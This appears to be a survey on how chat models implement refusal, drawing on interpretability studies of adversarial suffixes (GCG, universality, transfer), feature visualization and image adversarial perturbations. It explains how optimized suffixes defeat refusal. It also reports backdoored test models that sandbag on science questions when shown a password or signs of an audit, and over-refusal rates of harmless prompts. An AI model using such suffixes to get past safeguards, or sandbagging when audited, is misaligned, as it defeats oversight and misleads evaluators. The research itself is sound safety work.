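# What Optimized Adversarial Inputs Reveal About How Language Models Implement Refusal

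## Refusal, adversarial inputs and the question of where safety resides

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Companies turn these networks into chat models that answer questions and follow instructions, and train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with violence or illicit activity. Declining a request that the model treats as harmful is called refusal. Refusal works fairly well against plain requests but much less well against deliberate manipulation.

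An adversarial input is a string of text, or a pattern of pixels for models that accept images, that a computer search has tuned until the model answers requests it would otherwise refuse. The string usually looks like gibberish, yet the same string sometimes works on hundreds of unrelated requests. These inputs interest researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations behind a network's behaviour. The way a few meaningless tokens stop refusal should reveal something about how the model implements it, and whether refusal depends on one small part of the network or on many.

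### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token in web text, then post-train it. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes post-training as a combination of supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, reinforcement learning from human feedback (where human judgments of replies supply the reward) and direct preference optimization (which uses pairs of better and worse replies).

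Supervised training for refusal is simple. The developers mix harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, into ordinary requests paired with ordinary answers, and adjust the network's weights to make the target replies more probable. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the quantity to minimize as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

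where $x_h$ is a harmful request and $y_r$ a refusal, $x_b$ a benign request and $y_a$ an answer, and $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of the target reply. The coefficient $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance: a higher value buys caution at some cost in usefulness. Not much refusal data is necessary. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, a training mix with about 5 percent refusal pairs is often enough for safe replies to about 95 percent of toxic prompts.

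Reinforcement learning can then reward correct refusals directly. OpenAI has moved away from this approach. Its paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that penalizes unsafe output by severity and rewards helpfulness within the policy, so a partial, safe answer can also score well. Safety training therefore now produces other behaviours besides outright refusal, but most interpretability work on open models has examined outright refusal.

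The training method considerably affects how often a model refuses. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the same base models in three ways on largely the same material. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a stated judge counts as having obtained the refused content. On a set of 420 direct and disguised harmful prompts, the rate for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B was 65.5 percent. It fell to 34.3 percent after supervised fine-tuning, 6.7 percent after fine-tuning on written-out safety reasoning, and 1.2 percent after training with a preference method. The three trained versions also refused 34 to 60 percent of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 6 percent for the base model.

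### From request to reply

A forward pass is one run of the network from the text so far to a prediction of the next token. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the network looks up a vector for each. From then on it maintains one vector per token position, the residual stream, and passes it through a few dozen layers. With $x_i$ for the vector at position $i$, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as two additions:

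$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \mathrm{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{next}} = \tilde{x}_i + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}_i)$$

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream equals the original token vectors plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that all the layers use.

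The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads running in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. For position $i$, it assigns a weight $A_{ij}$ to each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$ to the stream at $i$. The weights $A_{ij}$ determine where the information comes from, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head moves. Because the weights sum to one, a head that attends more to one stretch of text attends less to the rest.

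The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single number from the vector at that position, scales a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) stresses that a neuron cannot compare tokens. If a neuron at the end of the prompt supports refusal, it does so by transforming signals that attention heads have already brought there.

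Chat software wraps each request in a template before passing it to the model. A marker opens the user's turn, the request follows, and a few fixed tokens then close the user's turn and open the assistant's. These last few are the chat-template tokens. They are identical for every request, but because attention only reaches backwards, they can gather information from the whole prompt, while a token in the middle of the request cannot reflect the words after it. The model also predicts the first token of its reply from the last template token. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, found that the safety decisions of many chat models rely heavily on information collected in this region. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the signal that separates harmful from harmless conversations was also strongest at the tokens that open the assistant's turn, in models from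 the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families.

### Adversarial suffixes and universality

An adversarial suffix is a string found by optimization and appended to a request to keep the model from refusing. The search resembles feature visualization, in which a researcher looks for the input that most strongly activates a chosen part of a network. The most widely used search algorithm is GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023.

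Universality is the share of unseen harmful requests on which one fixed adversarial input succeeds. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) produced 1,200 suffixes for a small Gemma 2 model and tested them on 741 harmful instructions. A classifier graded every reply from 0 to 1, and a grade of 0.65 or more counted as success. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 percent of the instructions and the strongest on 20 to 60 percent, even though each had been optimized against a single request.

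Universality and attack success rate are easy to confuse. An attacker who runs a new search for every request may succeed very often, but each success could exploit a different weakness. A universal input stays the same across requests, so we can infer more from its success. If the same suffix stops refusal on a request for malware and on a request for a forged document, which have almost no words in common, the model's handling of the two requests must share something that the suffix acts on.

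The inference so far is hard to dispute, but it does not identify what is shared. That could be a common refusal mechanism, the template tokens that appear in every prompt, or the model's general way of weighing recent text against earlier text. A suffix that works on 40 percent of requests also does not settle anything about the other 60 percent. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) doubt that one account will cover every jailbreak (a prompt that gets past refusal). They argue that different attacks may strengthen or suppress different internal concepts, and that the same attack may fail on another category of request. They therefore explain each successful jailbreak separately.

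### Five meanings of "localized"

Researchers call refusal localized if a small, specifiable set of elements implements it, and distributed if no small set does. Either claim depends on the kind of element considered. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) sorts the internal causes proposed in interpretability studies into layers, components such as neurons and heads, and directions. Work on refusal adds token positions and weights.

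Leong and colleagues report localization by token position, in the template region. Such a finding should also specify the layers it applies to, because the positions that matter can change with depth. Kumar and Ahuja looked for the smallest set of changes to a model's internal vectors that would restore refusal after a successful jailbreak. In the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective changes fell mostly on the tokens of the user's request, and by the middle layers they had shifted towards punctuation and template tokens.

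Which layers appear most important for refusal depends on how importance is measured. *Tripwire* (2026) selects the 2,500 neurons most associated with safety in each model and finds them clustered around layers 12 to 16 in two Llama models and layers 15 to 21 in Qwen2.5-7B. Nguyen and colleagues instead copy activations from one run into another, layer by layer, and find the largest effect on refusal in the late layers of all three of their models. Both results can be right, since a layer can hold many safety-associated neurons without being the one where swapping activations changes the output most.

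The boldest claims locate safety in specific components. Nguyen and colleagues list several. Huang and colleagues trace safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, Chen and colleagues attribute over 90 percent of the causal effect to 5 percent of neurons, and Kazemi and colleagues get past the safeguards through one neuron. The last result shows that one neuron is enough to break refusal, which is much weaker than showing that the neuron implements refusal. Mueller and colleagues note that an important head can also look dispensable, because other heads sometimes compensate when researchers ablate it (remove its contribution).

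A direction in activation space is a weighted combination of many coordinates of the residual stream. In each of 13 open chat models, Arditi and colleagues found a direction whose removal disables refusal, now generally called the refusal direction. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that this direction may be only one of several structures through which a model represents refusal.

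Finally, safety can be studied in the weights, which are what training changes. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes transplanting weights between models. Refusal transferred mainly with the MLP weights, and layers 8 to 11 stood out repeatedly. The study presents this as evidence of where the network stores safety-relevant information, but leaves open how the network computes with it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) also points out that changing behaviour by editing a component does not show that the component was necessary, or that it was the best one to edit.

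A mechanism can be localized in some of these senses and distributed in others. Suppose a model has 100 attention heads, five in each of 20 layers. When a request is harmful, every head adds 0.01 along one direction at the last template token, for a total of 1.0, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 0.5. Removing any one head lowers the total to 0.99, so the model still refuses, and it stops refusing only once 50 heads are gone. Removing the direction lowers the total to zero. This mechanism is localized in position and direction, and distributed over layers, components and weights. A suffix that drew half of every head's attention away from the request would lower the total to 0.5 and stop refusal on every harmful request, even though no single head is necessary for refusal.

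### Bottlenecks and sites of computation

All the relevant information in the invented model passes through the last template token, but the model may or may not compute the decision there. The 100 heads might each deliver a piece of evidence that the model adds up at that token, or they might carry copies of a decision the model made much earlier, at the tokens of the request. Erasing the signal at the last token stops refusal in both cases, so that experiment cannot distinguish between them.

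Bottlenecks of this sort also occur outside safety. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that models summarize the sentiment of a passage at commas and full stops, which carry no sentiment themselves. These summaries sometimes affected the model's answer more than the original phrases did. The paper called this a partial information bottleneck, partial because the original phrases still had some effect.

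*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports the closest real counterpart, for refusal, to the invented case. At the template token where the refusal decision is readable, activations in four open models vary along only 8 to 15 effective dimensions. At ordinary content tokens, they vary along more than 33 in the three models with a reported comparison. Many components write to this narrow channel. In OLMo-3-7B, the top attention head accounted for 11.7 percent of the heads' refusal-specific contribution, the top ten accounted for 45 percent, and reaching 80 percent took 67 heads. The MLPs supplied 38 percent of everything written at that site.

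An experiment on Llama-3.1-8B shows why the distinction between a bottleneck and the site of computation matters in practice. Reblitz-Richardson swapped activations between matched harmful and harmless requests. Swapping out the harmful content at layer 16, where the refusal decision is readable, had no detectable effect on refusal, while the same swap below layer 15 had a consistent effect. The model has probably already computed the decision by the layer where it becomes easy to read. The experiment used only 36 pairs of requests on one model, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

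### Why the answer matters for repairs

A safeguard with a single point of failure needs redundancy. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) describes one attempt to add it. The method finds the neurons whose suppression would most impair refusal, masks them, randomly disables some of the others, and retrains the model so that a wider set of neurons can produce refusals.

Such a repair has to match how refusal was localized. The hypothetical model already spreads its refusal over 100 heads, and adding another 100 would leave it just as vulnerable to the removal of one direction. For models whose weak point is a token position, Leong and colleagues found it promising to detach the safety mechanism from the template region.

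Redundancy may also lead a model to refuse more harmless prompts. Nguyen and colleagues trained versions of Gemma-2-9B with three methods. After supervised fine-tuning and after preference training, refusal was spread evenly over the components they tested, and these two versions refused 36.0 and 31.6 percent of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The version trained on safety reasoning had a more uneven internal structure and refused 0.8 percent. Across the three models they trained, no method achieved all three of the following: spreading refusal widely, preserving general capability and making refusal easy to correct with small edits.

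## How far a jailbreak search resembles feature visualization

Feature visualization and jailbreak searches both optimize inputs, and researchers have used the same algorithm for both. But feature visualization maximizes the activity of a part of the network that the researcher has picked, whereas a jailbreak search maximizes the probability of a particular reply. This difference limits what we can infer about refusal from a successful suffix alone.

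### Maximizing a chosen unit

Researchers developed feature visualization on image classifiers, whose input is a grid of pixels that a computer can adjust smoothly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and change the pixels step by step so that a chosen unit becomes more active. In general form, the method looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} \left[ f(x) - \lambda R(x) \right]$$

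where $X$ is the set of allowed inputs, $f(x)$ is the activation of the unit, $R(x)$ measures how unnatural the input is, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

The unit can be one neuron, a channel (the same detector applied at every position in the image), a whole layer or an output class. For an output class, $f$ can be the logit (the network's raw score for the class) or the probability, which also depends on the scores of the other classes. Olah and colleagues got better images from logits. The standard explanation is that the easiest way to make a class more probable is often to make the other classes less probable, although they add that probabilities may simply be harder to optimize.

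Without a penalty, the optimized image is mostly high-frequency noise that strongly activates the unit. Olah and colleagues consider these patterns closely related to adversarial examples. Some penalties discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and others favour images that still activate the unit after a small shift or rotation. The strongest use a learned model of real images. The penalty determines which of the many strongly activating inputs the search finds. A weak penalty may produce an input unlike anything the network processes in use. A very strong one produces a realistic picture, but it is hard to tell what came from the classifier and what came from the model of real images.

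A single optimized image can also show only part of what a neuron responds to. One neuron in the 2017 study appeared to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers added a term to make several optimized images differ, some had no eyes, and fur texture was a better description of what the neuron responded to. Later work showed that visualizations can also mislead in more serious ways.

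### The objective of a jailbreak search

Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, comes from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. For a request $q$ and a suffix $s$, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(s; q) = -\log p(y^* \mid q, s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(y^*_i \mid q, s, y^*_{<i})$$

where $y^*$ is an opening of $H$ tokens in which the model agrees to help and restates the request. The search repeatedly uses the gradient of this loss to shortlist single-token replacements, tries some of them, and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss.

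Zou and colleagues targeted an opening that agrees to the request. They expected that a model in a state where this opening is the most likely reply would usually go on to give the rest of the answer. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target because it would fit only one request, and a model could answer that request in many other ways. Targeting only the first token would be too little, since a suffix could then succeed by telling the model to forget the request and do something harmless.

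If we set $f = -\mathcal{L}$ and $\lambda = 0$, the formula for feature visualization becomes GCG's objective. A GCG suffix therefore corresponds to an image made without any penalty, and unsurprisingly looks like gibberish.

The more important difference is in $f$. The complication with class probabilities applies here too. Suppose a model has only two openings, a refusal with a score of 4 and an agreement with a score of 0. Its probability of agreeing is $1/(1+e^4)$, or about 2 percent. A suffix that raises the agreement score to 8 brings the probability to 98 percent, and so does a suffix that lowers the refusal score to −4. Both suffixes have the same loss, but only the second weakens the signal for refusal.

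In a real network, a suffix can work in more ways than this. It might make the request look harmless, keep information about the request from reaching the template tokens, or make an agreeable first word more likely without changing the model's assessment of harm. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) point out in *ADAPT* that an attack on behaviour can succeed through several mechanisms, perhaps at the same time, whereas a search for a chosen internal direction fixes in advance which part of the network it targets.

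In feature visualization, the researcher chooses which part of the model to activate, but this doesn't determine how the input activates it. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, would like to see searches that activate the same feature through different upstream circuits, which assumes that one feature can have several. Feature visualization therefore answers a narrower question than how a part of the model works, but the researcher knows which part the answer concerns.

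### What averaging over requests removes

To find a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues searched for a single suffix that lowered the total loss over 25 harmful requests. It worked on 100 percent of those requests for Vicuna-7B and 88 percent for Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open models from 2023. On 100 other requests, it worked on 98 percent for Vicuna and 84 percent for Llama.

The effect of adding up the losses is easiest to see if we split the loss on request $j$ into a shared part and a part peculiar to that request:

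$$\mathcal{L}(s; q_j) = c(s) + d_j(s), \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(s; q_j) = c(s) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} d_j(s)$$

Here $d_j(s)$ averages to zero over all the requests the researcher might have drawn. For any fixed suffix, the last term shrinks as $n$ grows, so a trick that depends on the wording of one request contributes little to the average. The optimizer can still exploit peculiarities of the $n$ requests it optimizes on, which is why the test on other requests matters. The drops of two and four percentage points suggest that it did so only slightly.

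The remaining term, $c(s)$, covers everything the requests have in common. This includes any shared refusal mechanism, the template tokens, the form of the requests (short instructions in English), and the first words of the target reply, which hardly vary between requests. Averaging also does not guarantee that a suffix works through a single mechanism. The total loss can fall just as well when one part of the suffix works on some requests through one mechanism and another part works on the rest through a different one.

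The same split suggests why a suffix fitted to one request often works on others. The loss includes the shared part, $c(s)$, even when $n$ is 1. If lowering $c(s)$ is easier than exploiting the request's wording, the search will produce a fairly universal suffix without averaging.

How often this happens depends on the model. When Ben-Tov and colleagues fitted suffixes to single requests, the average universality was 11 percent for Gemma-2-2B, 2 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 35 percent for Qwen2.5-1.5B. They also compared these suffixes with one fitted to ten requests at once, and repeated the comparison three times. No single-request suffix did better than the ten-request one for Gemma, but more than a third did for Llama and about a third did for Qwen.

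Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that many suffixes do more than make an agreeing opening more probable, which is what GCG optimizes them to do. An attacker who can write the first words of the model's reply can insert that opening directly. The optimized suffixes still raised the success rate of this attack.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) provide more evidence in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, for four models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, and tried each of the resulting 10,000 suffixes per model on all the other requests. Suffixes transferred better to requests similar in meaning to their source request, but similarity explained less than 5 percent of the variance in success for every model, which is less than we would expect if suffixes exploited the content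 of their source request. When the statistical analysis also allowed for differences between individual suffixes and between target requests, it explained 61 to 79 percent, because some suffixes are more potent and some requests are easier to jailbreak. A few suffixes failed on their own request but worked on others. How far a suffix moved the model's activations away from the refusal direction predicted transfer better than similarity did.

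These results fit the idea that suffixes mostly act on something shared. They cannot show that the shared element is refusal itself, because all the requests came from one benchmark and every model received them in its usual template.

A low loss does not guarantee universality either. *AnchorRep* (2026), which proposes a defence against suffix attacks, reports that suffixes with a higher final loss transferred better to other requests. The paper's hypothesis is that heavily optimized suffixes overfit the wording of their source request. Zou and colleagues had seen signs of similar overfitting when they tried suffixes on models not used in the search. If the hypothesis is right, the last reductions in loss come from $d_j$, not $c$, and the suffix with the lowest loss may be a poor choice for studying what requests share.

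### Feature visualization in language models

Text is harder to optimize than an image because no token lies halfway between two others. GCG offered a practical way around this problem, and Thompson and colleagues adapted it to study the inside of a model. They replaced the agreeing opening with a target of their choice and added a penalty for improbable text:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \log m(t_{i+1} \mid t_{\le i})$$

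where $t$ is a prompt of $n$ tokens and $m$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The average of $-\log m$ is the cross-entropy of the prompt, which is low for ordinary text and high for gibberish. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps several prompts at once, each with its own value of $\lambda$. The researcher ends up with a range of prompts, from fluent ones that activate the target weakly to garbled ones that activate it strongly. With a single prompt and $\lambda = 0$, EPO is the same as GCG.

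Thompson and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-12B, an open model, with output tokens, neurons and random directions in the residual stream as targets. The results for output tokens clearly show a trade-off between fluency and effect. When the aim was to make "dog" the next token, "dog" scored 1.6 below its strongest competitor with a prompt whose perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy) was 72. "Dog" was ahead by 3.2 at a perplexity of 208 and by 4.6 at 18,840, so most of the gain came with a modest loss of fluency.

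One neuron responded to phrases that introduce examples. The optimized prompts activated it with misspellings of such phrases and with several of them run together, which rarely appear in ordinary text. But across 60 runs from different random starting points, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Many unrelated prompts could also push this neuron up to about 5, so a researcher with only one unlucky run could easily have misjudged what it responds to.

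The usual alternative is to run the model over a large body of text and collect the passages that activate the target most. Thompson and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 random directions at each of seven layers. Unrestricted optimization activated these directions more strongly than the best passages from 100 million tokens of text. But the text search did slightly better when they counted only optimized prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly the upper limit for ordinary text, so the advantage of optimization on random directions came from unnatural prompts. However, optimized prompts activated the neuron for examples more strongly than natural text did, even at similar fluency.

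### Fluency and activation strength

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward targets. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) therefore targeted the features of sparse autoencoders in *ContextBench*. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to represent a model's activations with a few active features, each meant to be interpretable. They selected 205 features from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B and scored each prompt by how strongly it activated the target feature, relative to the strongest example from natural text. Prompts counted only if their cross-entropy was between 3 and 9, with the lower limit excluding repetitive text. Cross-entropy is a crude measure of fluency, but it agreed closely with five annotators' ratings of 80 sentences (a rank correlation of 0.94).

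EPO reached a higher activation than the strongest natural examples on about 95 percent of the Gemma features. GCG did so on 69 percent, and most of its prompts were too garbled to count. GPT-4o had a description of each feature and its top examples but no access to the model's internals, and it beat natural text on only 17 percent. Graham and colleagues also built two variants of EPO in which a second model periodically rewrites the prompts, and the better one beat plain EPO on 60 percent of the features. Some of the optimized prompts exposed errors in the existing descriptions. For instance, one feature responded mostly to the number 1, but its description had misled GPT-4o.

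Cardoso and colleagues arrived at a different ranking. Their method, ADAPT, builds prompts from likely continuations, then alternates between gradient-guided replacements and tokens to which the model assigns a high probability. They tested it on 486 sparse-autoencoder features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 percent of the features and than EPO on 78.6 percent. GCG also beat EPO, on 63.2 percent, although EPO had beaten GCG on 92.4 percent in ContextBench. The two studies measured different things. ContextBench discarded prompts outside its fluency range, which hurt GCG most, while Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations and took the best of six independent GCG prompts for each feature.

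Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty keeps the search from getting stuck and whether it makes the prompts easier to interpret. On 50 mostly difficult features, stronger penalties led to lower activation. Three raters, one of them an author, scored the interpretability of prompts for 60 features on a scale from 1 to 5, and a moderate penalty made no significant difference. Interpretability did correlate with activation, with a coefficient of 0.645 for GCG prompts without a penalty.

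This is good evidence that gibberish can be informative, but the raters already had an explanation of each feature and its top natural examples. They judged whether a prompt matched a known feature, which is easier than identifying the feature from the prompt. An analyst with a string that stops refusal has no such explanation to compare it with.

Fluency may also matter more when the target is behaviour, because fluent text and gibberish may get past refusal in different ways. A fluency penalty could then change the mechanism the search finds as well as the prompts. With an internal target, the researcher has already fixed the site, so the penalty changes only which prompts activate it. Graham and colleagues argue for fluent prompts for other reasons, mainly that they are more likely to occur in real use.

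### Searching for known triggers

ContextBench also includes ten models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that fine-tuning has tied to a particular trigger. Some of the models sandbag, meaning they deliberately give wrong answers, on science questions when the prompt contains a password or signs of an audit. One prints a hostile phrase in response to news headlines from July 2023, and the others stop refusing harmful requests when they receive a password. Graham and colleagues knew every trigger, so they could check whether a search for the behaviour found its trigger.

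The searches rarely recovered the triggers for hidden behaviours. They optimized inputs to produce the output tokens typical of each behaviour. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1 percent of cases and GCG in 2.5 percent. Neither recovered a password of two or three tokens, and neither found the audit trigger. Both methods replace one token at a time, and getting only part of a password right does not improve the score.

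Some searches found prompts that produced the behaviour without the trigger. In one case, EPO inserted a second question that made the model answer the original question wrongly. In another, the prompt diverted the model to a different task. These prompts succeeded by a purely behavioural measure, but they are not evidence about the backdoor.

Graham and colleagues got much better results when they targeted the model's internal activations. They trained a linear probe to detect the audit trigger, then ran EPO on the probe's direction. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a single direction in the activations. The new prompts were much closer to the trigger and caused sandbagging in nearly 100 percent of cases. However, training the probe required examples of the trigger, so the researchers had to know the trigger in advance.

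The same problem arises with refusal. A researcher who searches for inputs that suppress the refusal direction must have found that direction first. The search can then show which inputs affect the direction, but it cannot provide independent evidence that refusal depends on it. The low recovery rates may not carry over to refusal, because a password is an unusually narrow target and a model refuses many kinds of requests.

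### What an analyst should record

Changing the target can reverse a result. In ContextBench, EPO had a large lead over GCG when the target was the highest activation at any token, but GCG did better on 68.4 percent of the features when the target was the average activation over the whole prompt. A record of a jailbreak search should give the exact wording of the target reply, how many of its tokens count toward the objective, and whether the search used logits or probabilities.

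The input space is the set of all strings that the search can return. The possible solutions depend on whether the search writes a whole prompt, a suffix to a fixed request or one sentence in the middle of a story, and on which words are forbidden. Thompson and colleagues excluded the target word from their prompts because the search otherwise often just repeated it. ContextBench has 500 tasks in which the search rewrites one sentence of a story to make a chosen word the likely continuation. In 8 of a sample of 20 stories, EPO simply inserted the chosen word. In another story, the chosen word was "rash" in the sense of hasty, but EPO added a mention of shingles, which fits the skin condition instead.

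The analyst should state the weight of the naturalness penalty and which language model computes it, since a string that is improbable under one model may be more probable under another. For GCG, the analyst should report a penalty of zero. The number of requests means little without a description of how they were chosen and a separate set for testing. If all 25 are about weapons, for example, the shared part of the loss includes whatever is specific to weapons.

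Finally, the record should include the number of independent runs and the result of each. Cardoso and colleagues started GCG several times from the same prompt, and the final activations typically differed by 20 percent of the strongest natural example. If an analyst reports only the best string, readers cannot tell whether the other runs failed or found something else that worked equally well. Even when two runs succeed with different strings, readers cannot tell from the loss whether the runs found two separate ways past refusal or two versions of the same one.

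## What can be read from the optimized string or image itself

An analyst can examine an optimized input without access to the network's activations. Most suffixes lack an obvious meaning, such as an instruction to play a role, that would suggest why refusal failed. Research on image classifiers dealt with the same problem several years earlier and found that a pattern can carry information for a network even when it looks like noise to people.

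### Universal perturbations of images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that changes a classifier's label for most photographs. A pattern $v$ qualifies if

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr_x\left[\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\right] \ge 1-\delta$$

where $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label for image $x$, $\xi$ limits the size of the pattern, and $\delta$ is the share of images on which it may fail. The algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern leaves a label unchanged, the algorithm adds the smallest change that would alter it, then shrinks the total back to the size limit.

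Patterns built from 10,000 images and tested on 50,000 others changed 78 to 94 percent of the labels, depending on which of six networks was attacked. No pixel value changed by more than 10, while the largest value in a typical image was about 250. A pattern built from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed over 30 percent of the labels in one network.

At a size where the universal pattern changed 85 percent of one network's labels, random patterns changed only 10 percent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to similarities in the classifier's decision boundaries around different images. They computed the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many images and found that most of these perturbations lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector from the 100 leading directions of that subspace changed the labels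 of 38 percent of new images.

The new labels were more informative than the patterns themselves. The patterns moved most images to a few dominant labels, although the algorithm did not aim at any particular label. When the researchers processed the images in a different order, they got patterns that looked similar but were nearly perpendicular as vectors, so a detailed study of one pattern would have described only one of many solutions.

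### Directions the classifier relies on

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) tested whether classifiers also use these vulnerable directions to classify ordinary images. They treated each image as a vector of pixel values and found the directions along which the boundary around each class curves most sharply. Moving an image along one of these directions steadily raised or lowered the score for that class, largely regardless of what the image showed. In one network, adding faint diamond-shaped stripes to a picture of a deer changed its label to "frog".

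Jetley and colleagues then kept only the images' components along selected directions. The networks often classified nearly as well with a relatively small number of the most sharply curved directions as with the full images, while the flattest directions were of little use. Standard attacks mostly changed images along the same curved directions, and an attack confined to less useful directions had to make much larger changes. These networks therefore depend for their accuracy on largely the same features that make them vulnerable.

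If so, a defence that discards vulnerable directions should also reduce accuracy. The researchers tested this by shrinking images from 227 to 100 pixels a side, then enlarging them before classification. The success rate of attacks computed for the original network fell from 100 to 42 percent, but accuracy also fell, from 58 to 48 percent. Making the attacks ten times stronger raised their success rate to 88 percent.

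When displayed as pictures, however, the directions showed only low-level structure with no clear connection to their classes, so nobody could have worked out their role by looking at them. People may still pick up something from adversarial images. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give each image. They did better than chance on most of the images, though they had a list of labels to choose from.

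A correlation test can separate the effect of a perturbation from that of the image. In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) recorded a network's scores for all classes on the image alone, the perturbation alone and the two combined. They measured how strongly the combined scores correlated with each of the other two sets. When the perturbation was moderate random noise, the combined scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the image's scores, but when it was a universal perturbation targeting the class "sea lion", they followed the perturbation's scores and had almost no correlation with the image's. They conclude that the perturbation contains the features and the image acts as noise.

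A perturbation fitted to a single image, by contrast, had little in common with the combined result when viewed on its own, and it formed features of the target class only together with its image. Most of this analysis used one randomly chosen photograph, so the evidence is weak. But the researchers also built universal perturbations using unrelated images in place of the original training images and got comparable results, which makes sense if the images serve only as background.

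### Predictive features that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a general explanation. They define a feature as a function $f$ that assigns a number to each image. For a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst small change that an attacker can make:

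$$\mathbb{E}\left[y f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose a classifier receives two measurements. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both distinguish the classes equally well, so an accurate classifier uses both and gives the second ten times as much weight to make up for its smaller scale. The second is much easier for an attacker to manipulate, because moving it from one class average to the other takes a shift of only 0.2, compared with 2 for the first.

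To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training photograph a random target class. They added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network output that class, then relabelled the photograph as that class. They trained new networks on these photographs, most of which look mislabelled to a person, and tested the networks on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

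The new networks reached 63.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, compared with 95.3 percent after training on the original data. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, they reached 87.9 percent, compared with 96.6 percent. In a harder version of the experiment, a fixed rule determined the target class from the true class, so the visible content was consistently paired with the wrong label. The networks still reached 43.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 percent on the simplified ImageNet.

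These results are hard to explain unless the perturbations contain patterns that also predict the class of ordinary photographs. But they do not show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite a construction by Nakkiran in which the perturbations do not use such patterns, and a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images from them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) favours a rival account based on superposition, the idea that networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

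### Why robust training makes patterns more legible

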